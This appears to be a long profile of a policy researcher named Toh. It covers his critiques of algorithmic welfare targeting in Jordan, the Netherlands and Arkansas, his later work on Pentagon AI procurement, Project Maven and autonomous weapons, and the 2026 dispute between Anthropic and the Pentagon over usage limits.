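- **Electricity and water:** A family that uses more of either ranks as less poor. But poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old, wasteful appliances. Nearly everyone the researchers asked used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, against a national median of 300.
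- **Cars:** A car less than five years old rules a family out, and an older one counts against it. In al-Burbaita, a poor southern village, people need cars to fetch water, even if they cannot always afford the diesel. An activist there had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name to help them qualify.
- **Businesses:** A business worth 3,000 dinars or more also rules a family out, whatever it owes. A tailor in Amman who had borrowed 12,000 dinars to pay for basics suspected that he had lost his support because of his shop.
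- **Family size:** Larger families rank as poorer, but only Jordanian members count. Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship on to their children, so a woman with a foreign husband and three children counts as a household of one.

The application form made the data worse. The fund rejected forms on which expenses exceeded income by more than about 20 percent, because many applicants had claimed high costs and no income. Some applicants said the form allowed no gap at all. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460, and relatives abroad sometimes covered the difference. Ten applicants told the researchers they had raised their income or lowered their expenses so that the form would be accepted. Anyone who overstated their income risked a lower place in the ranking, because the formula uses declared income when it is higher than the estimate.

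Home visits were supposed to catch mistakes, but they allowed officials' ideas of what poverty looks like to influence assessments. During one video visit, an interviewer asked a couple to point the camera at something messy. The fund received about 100,000 appeals in roughly the first nine months of 2022, and its call centre had 13 operators.

These findings do not show how often the formula ranks people wrongly. Rejected applicants could only guess at the reason. The fund replied that a quarter of the families it supports own cars, and that only a new car or a larger business excludes an applicant by itself. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect formula would have turned most of them away. Toh's evidence against particular indicators is much stronger. Only the fund could have settled how often the formula was wrong, by publishing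 its error rates.

Toh proposed that the state stop ranking households and move to universal social protection, which gives benefits to everyone in a broad group, such as children, disabled people or older people, whatever their income. A birth certificate is enough to prove that a child qualifies. The state needs far less personal data, and neighbours can see why one family receives money and another does not. Development Pathways, a consultancy, estimated that a modest package for Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or under 1 percent of national income, rising to slightly over 2 percent by 2035. Toh suggested starting with the youngest children if money was short. In the meantime, he wanted the fund to publish its indicators and weights and to admit the families of Jordanian women with foreign husbands.

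The World Bank said that it also supported universal protection, but that each country had to take account of its finances. It called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty. It argued that a government with little money does the most good by giving it to the poorest, and reported that many finance ministries value a formula because it keeps political favours out of welfare. But nine people told the researchers that they suspected nepotism in Takaful, which the researchers could not verify.

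The Bank's argument about money is harder to answer than its defence of the formula. The fund's cash transfer budget was 240 million dinars in 2023, according to a World Bank fact sheet, not far below the first-year cost of the universal package. Because universal benefits also go to comfortable families, many of the poorest households would probably get less than they do now if Jordan spent roughly the same amount that way. Toh, like the International Labour Organization, believed that governments could find new revenue and that the spending would stimulate the economy. Finding that revenue would not have been easy, since Jordan's last tax rises had brought protesters onto the streets.

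Jordan kept the targeted programme. The fund's monthly support, including its older schemes, reached 220,000 households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018. The Bank and the fund were already revising the formula when Toh published, and expected to release an evaluation that July. In February 2024, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) at New York University still described Takaful as an automated programme and listed similar World Bank projects in Morocco, Iraq, Egypt and elsewhere. After Toh left, Human Rights Watch (2024) made the same case against Lebanon's proxy means test, which used more than 40 indicators to identify the poorest 20 percent.

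### Welfare fraud, gig work and the EU

One of Toh's first articles for the organisation, in November 2019, was about a Dutch court case over SyRI, a system that combined records from different government bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it for violating the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. Toh called the ruling a victory for the rights of the poor.

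He summarised his view of gig work in the title of an October 2022 article, *Gig Workers Think They Work For Themselves. They Don't*. Delivery and ride-hailing app companies usually treat their workers as independent contractors, although their software assigns jobs, sets pay and can shut workers out. Human Rights Watch continued this work without him. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Oppression of the Algorithm* (2025) quotes the organisation's later finding that employers increasingly use algorithms to hire, pay, discipline and fire people.

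Toh called for EU regulation of AI in January 2021, and he later found the drafts too weak on welfare. The drafts would have banned "general purpose" social scoring, in which a government gives each person a single score that follows them through life. Toh objected that existing fraud-detection systems score people for a single purpose and can still cause them to lose their income. He wanted the EU to extend the ban to abuses in public services. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. The final wording also covers scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, so it may apply to some welfare systems.

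### Where attention to AI should go

Toh drew these cases together in Lawfare's *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About* (2024). He wrote it two months after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired and quickly rehired its chief executive. At the time, debate was mostly about chatbots and the long-term dangers of AI. Toh argued that this focus drew attention away from simpler systems that already determined whether people could afford food, housing and care.

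Several of his examples were about fraud detection. Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents of child benefit fraud, using an algorithm that disproportionately flagged poor families and ethnic minorities. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In France, *Le Monde* found that a social security algorithm was more likely to trigger audits of single parents and disabled people. Toh also doubted that such systems were worth using. In Copenhagen, leads from Denmark's algorithm accounted for only 13 percent of the cases that officials investigated.

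One of his examples was Arkansas, which had replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. At the same time, the state cut the weekly maximum from 56 hours to 46. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, successfully challenged the system in 2017. The state then brought in another algorithm and told health officials to check its results, but the arbitrary cuts continued. A 71-year-old woman who sued over them said she had gone hungry and missed medical appointments.

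Toh concluded that human review and bias checks achieve little when a system is meant to save money. He argued that governments should ban uses of AI whose risks they cannot adequately reduce and, for other uses, examine the policy before the software. The security engineer Alec Muffett welcomed this as a sign that campaigners were starting to see government policy as the bigger problem.

The Arkansas case supports that conclusion well. It is weaker support for Toh's complaint about attention, since a government can regulate benefit systems and advanced AI at the same time. He also dismissed talk of existential risk as "speculation", a description that has become harder to defend as AI models have grown far more capable. But the welfare fixes he wanted didn't depend on the outcome of that debate. For example, the DWP could have averaged people's earnings in 2020, and Jordan could have counted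 all of a woman's children.

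## What has he worked on since returning to the Brennan Center?

By 2024 Toh was back at the Brennan Center as senior counsel, the title Federal News Network used when it interviewed him that year about new White House rules on AI. An archived copy of his Brennan Center biography from January 2025 lists the same title. By March 2026 his title also included "manager".

Most of his writing since then is about how the Pentagon buys AI. The longest piece, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), draws on procurement records and interviews with experts. He wrote it with Emile Ayoub, another senior counsel in the program. Two shorter articles are about Congress's annual defence policy bill. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025), he and Julia Gledhill, who studies military spending, criticised plans to loosen pricing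 and testing rules. He wrote *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) shortly before the bill passed.

### Waivers and national security

The rules he discussed in 2024 came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Before an agency used AI that could affect people's rights or safety, it had to assess whether its benefits outweighed its costs and whether a method without AI would work better. Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor the risks and tell people about it.

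Toh told Federal News Network that this was one of the most robust frameworks available but had two major loopholes. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would impede critical operations. The officer could also decide that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision, which exempted the system from the rules. An immigration service could say, for example, that its software only advises the staff who make the decisions.

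He accepted some waivers. He thought agencies could keep genuinely classified details from the public but should never skip the impact assessment. An agency in a hurry could do a short one first and a fuller one later. This is a good answer to the usual argument about emergencies, since a short assessment takes little time and a harmful system can ruin the operation it was meant to help.

National security systems had separate rules. President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) banned a few uses of AI and required testing and risk assessments for "high-impact" ones, such as classifying a person as a terrorist. Toh and Ayoub considered it weaker than the OMB rules. Agencies did not have to support their impact assessments with specific metrics. They had to list their high-impact systems but did not have to show Congress the list. Chief AI officers could renew the one-year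 waivers indefinitely.

Agencies could waive a safeguard on the ground that it would itself increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. Toh and Ayoub could not see how that might happen, but an agency testing a system for racial bias, for instance, may have to collect data on people's race. Their objection to another ground, "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", is more convincing, because an official could describe almost any delay that way. They wanted agencies to grant waivers only for specific and serious security reasons, with a plan for bringing the system into compliance.

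NSM-25 also left agencies to decide how limits on foreign intelligence surveillance apply to AI, a gap that Toh would have recognised from his earlier work on Executive Order 12333. Intelligence agencies can also buy Americans' data instead of intercepting it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought smartphone location records from data brokers, companies that collect personal information from apps and advertisers and sell it. Toh and Ayoub asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data that the law otherwise protects. They also asked Congress to adapt the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to AI.

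### Who sells what

Toh and Ayoub examined Palantir and Anduril most closely. Alex Karp and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel started Palantir after the September 11 attacks. Its software combines a customer's separate databases and analyses the combined data. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded Anduril in 2017. It sells drones, surveillance towers and anti-drone weapons that run on its Lattice software, which identifies and tracks people and objects.

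Palantir and Anduril are still small beside the traditional contractors. In the 2025 fiscal year, Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts and Anduril $912 million, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. But they are growing much faster than most. Between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defence revenue typically rose by 54 percent a year and Anduril's by 143 percent.

The Pentagon's total spending on AI is hard to establish because some programmes are secret and others mix AI with ordinary equipment. Toh and Ayoub estimated that the main programmes could cost more than $75 billion. The Brennan Center's explainer *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) restated this as at least some $75 billion that the Pentagon "has allocated" since 2016. That wording is too strong because the large sums include contract ceilings, the most the government may spend, and some ceilings are far above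 what it had committed when Toh and Ayoub compiled their figures.

| Company and buyer | What the contract covers | Committed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Army (2025) | Commercial software, including Maven licences | $71 million | $10 billion |
| Palantir, Army and Pentagon AI office (2024) | Development of the Maven Smart System | $293 million | $1.275 billion |
| Anduril, Army (2025) | Augmented-reality headsets for soldiers | $139 million | $22 billion |
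| Anduril, Special Operations Command (2022) | Defences against drones and missiles | $906 million | $968 million |
| Anduril, border agency (2020) | Surveillance towers | $862 million | $2 billion |
| Scale AI, Army (2020) | Labelling of data to train AI | $106 million | $110 million |

Toh and Ayoub feared that a few technology firms would replace the few arms makers that now dominate defence. Smaller companies such as Saildrone and Shield AI, which make unmanned boats and drones, already rely on Palantir for key components. They also described the industry's growing access to government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, oversees the Army's purchasing strategy as its undersecretary, although he has promised to stay out of most matters that affect the company. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, advises the Army on AI as a lieutenant colonel in its reserve.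 These appointments create conflicts of interest, but Toh and Ayoub did not show that any of them had affected a purchase.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the best example of how these concerns fit together. The Pentagon started it in 2017 with Google, Palantir and other companies to find people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines that footage with radar, phone locations, social media and other data to show commanders the battlefield and help them choose targets. According to the Brennan Center, the system also includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, which speeds up the analysis and simulates battlefield scenarios.

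The Army bought Maven licences as a "commercial item", a label that Toh and Ayoub explained exempts the seller from a federal pricing rule. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a company that sells to the government without enough competition must certify its costs and prices if the contract is large. If the figures are wrong, the government can demand a price adjustment. Commercial items are exempt because other customers supposedly keep their prices down. In the 1990s Congress extended the exemption to military technology "of a type" that businesses or the public use.

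Maven seems to qualify as a commercial product because its analytics resemble software that Palantir sells to companies for managing supply chains. But a shipping company doesn't need software that handles classified intelligence, so the commercial price is a poor guide to what Maven should cost. Honeywell doubled the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after it received the commercial label. Toh and Ayoub offered no evidence that Palantir had overcharged for Maven, and their examples of overcharging came mostly from engines and spare parts.

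The Pentagon blames the 1962 law for slow contracts and would rather rely on competition. Other critics say the paperwork keeps new companies out. Toh and Ayoub replied that the law requires companies to report only costs they already track, and that the government reimburses them for complying. They could have added that federal law already exempts companies that do not usually sell to the military. Congress had raised the threshold for certified data to $10 million by 2025, but Toh and Ayoub wanted it lowered to $750,000.

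The Pentagon can also avoid the usual rules by using an "Other Transaction", a flexible agreement that Congress created in 1989 to attract universities and other newcomers. These agreements are exempt from both the pricing law and the normal competition requirements. Annual spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and most of the money went to the big traditional contractors. In 2025, the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $800 million with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

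Defence officials make a strong case that Maven saves time. The Jerusalem Post quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that it replaced eight or nine separate systems. A Palantir architect said that about 20 operators now do work that once took some 2,000 intelligence officers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the military used Maven and Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

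Speed is little evidence that the targets were right. Toh and Ayoub cited a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Those figures are old for a technology that changes so quickly, and Toh and Ayoub accepted that accuracy may improve.

Their argument about human checks is less likely to become outdated. People under pressure tend to defer to a computer's answer, a habit known as automation bias. According to press reports from Gaza, some Israeli analysts confirmed AI recommendations with one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and others did not confirm them at all. If only 20 operators had handled Maven's first day in Iran, each would have had about 50 targets to check. Commanders and lawyers may have reviewed them too, but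 they would have had the same time pressure.

### Testing before use

Toh and Ayoub thought the Pentagon was cutting the people who could catch such errors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office was responsible for 268 systems.

Toh and Ayoub's most expensive example of poor testing is the Army's augmented-reality headset. Microsoft won the contract, worth up to $22 billion, in 2021. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not set basic measures for whether soldiers would accept the device. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman disclosed that year that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical problem. Anduril took over in 2025, and the Army still had no effective prototype when Toh and Ayoub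 wrote.

Supporters of faster buying say the greater danger is falling behind China. Sankar has argued that the West has lost its power to deter because of regulation and bureaucracy. A Pentagon memo that Lawfare quotes states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Toh and Ayoub responded by citing the American drones that start-ups sent to Ukraine. Many could not fly as far or carry as much as the companies had advertised, and Russian jamming disrupted their software. Weapons that fail like this do not deter anyone. But the example also partly supports the other side, because the companies learned about the flaws by getting their drones to the front early. It supports small trials better than long delays, and is strongest as an argument against buying thousands of an untested model.

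The Pentagon may also lack the information to test what it buys. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, has called AI inside secret government work a "double black box", since outsiders can see neither the operation nor the model's reasoning. Toh and Ayoub added a third box, the company's trade secrets. According to an Army memo from September 2025, the Army could not control what users did or saw in a communications system built by Palantir, Anduril and others. The Army said it had fixed the problem immediately. Toh and Ayoub wanted the Pentagon to use its bargaining power to get the data it needs for audits. They also wanted it to publish unclassified summaries of the AI systems it uses.

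### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can act on their own. A drone is semi-autonomous if it finds a radar station and waits for an operator's approval before firing, and autonomous if it can find and attack the station without further human intervention. The directive allows both, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The design must permit "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

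The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, reads the phrase as covering broader decisions about how, where and why to use the weapon, rather than requiring a person to approve every shot. Toh and Ayoub wanted a minimum level of human control between the choice of a target and the shot, so that an operator could stop an attack on a building that the software had mistaken for a military one.

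They also objected that the Pentagon can skip the review for an "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever required the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. It may have built no such weapons, or found ways to keep them outside the process. Congress began to require reports on waivers in 2025. Toh called this "the bare minimum" in a podcast interview, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). He and Ayoub asked Congress to define the human judgment required, ban weapons that do not allow for it and limit urgent exceptions to real emergencies.

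Congress has been more active on AI security. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act requires a department-wide policy for protecting AI from cyberattacks, with standards that contractors will have to meet. Those rules may prevent an enemy from tampering with a targeting system, but they do not specify when the system may fire.

### Anthropic's limits on the military

These questions became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". A senior official told Axios that the two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating each use with a company was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, published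 in the Washington Examiner, argued that corporate terms of service should not override lawful military decisions.

Toh responded to Hendrix by asking whether the disputed uses were lawful. He thought large-scale analysis of Americans' personal data conflicted with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, although he acknowledged that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress had directly addressed the issue. He also doubted that autonomous weapons could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require.

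Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in American law, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who appeared on the podcast with Toh, said such work was outside the department's traditional role, but Toh pointed out that the National Security Agency is part of the department. Military surveillance abroad also picks up Americans' messages, as his 2016 study had explained, and data brokers do not separate Americans' records from everyone else's, so a model that searches this material will analyse Americans' data too. Toh showed how the surveillance could happen without anyone planning it, but not that it was happening.

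While they were talking, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar the company from defence contracts. Toh doubted that Hegseth had the authority. The law Toh cited covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and it allows exclusion only when no milder measure is reasonably available. Hegseth could have kept negotiating or cancelled the contract. In March 2026 a federal judge halted the designation in a preliminary ruling and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. The judge also said the Pentagon could just stop using Claude.

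But Toh called on Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to companies. He said the dispute had exposed the weakness of relying on a company to enforce constitutional and legal restrictions. To that extent, he agreed with the Pentagon's defenders that a contractor's terms should not determine how the country fights.

Toh was less persuasive about speed. He argued that safeguards and progress were compatible, because Claude was one of the best models even though Anthropic had developed it with these restrictions in mind. That is a fair reply to people who think safety makes AI worse, but the Pentagon already considered Claude a good model and wanted to decide for itself how to use it.

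### Policy since June 2026

President Trump has since sided with the Pentagon. On 5 June 2026 he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI in national security, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum revokes Biden-era safeguards and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with limited waivers for pressing needs, as Breaking Defense reports. The Pentagon had already expanded its classified AI work to eight companies in May, leaving out Anthropic, according to CSET's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

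The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25, removing both its safeguards and the loopholes that Toh and Ayoub wanted to close. It still requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. The rescission matters for Maven in particular because NSM-25 had apparently covered software that recommends targets, while Directive 3000.09 covers the weapons that strike them.

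Some lawmakers want to extend the directive to fill that gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change". The revision could bring systems like Maven under rules about human judgment before anyone connects them to a weapon.
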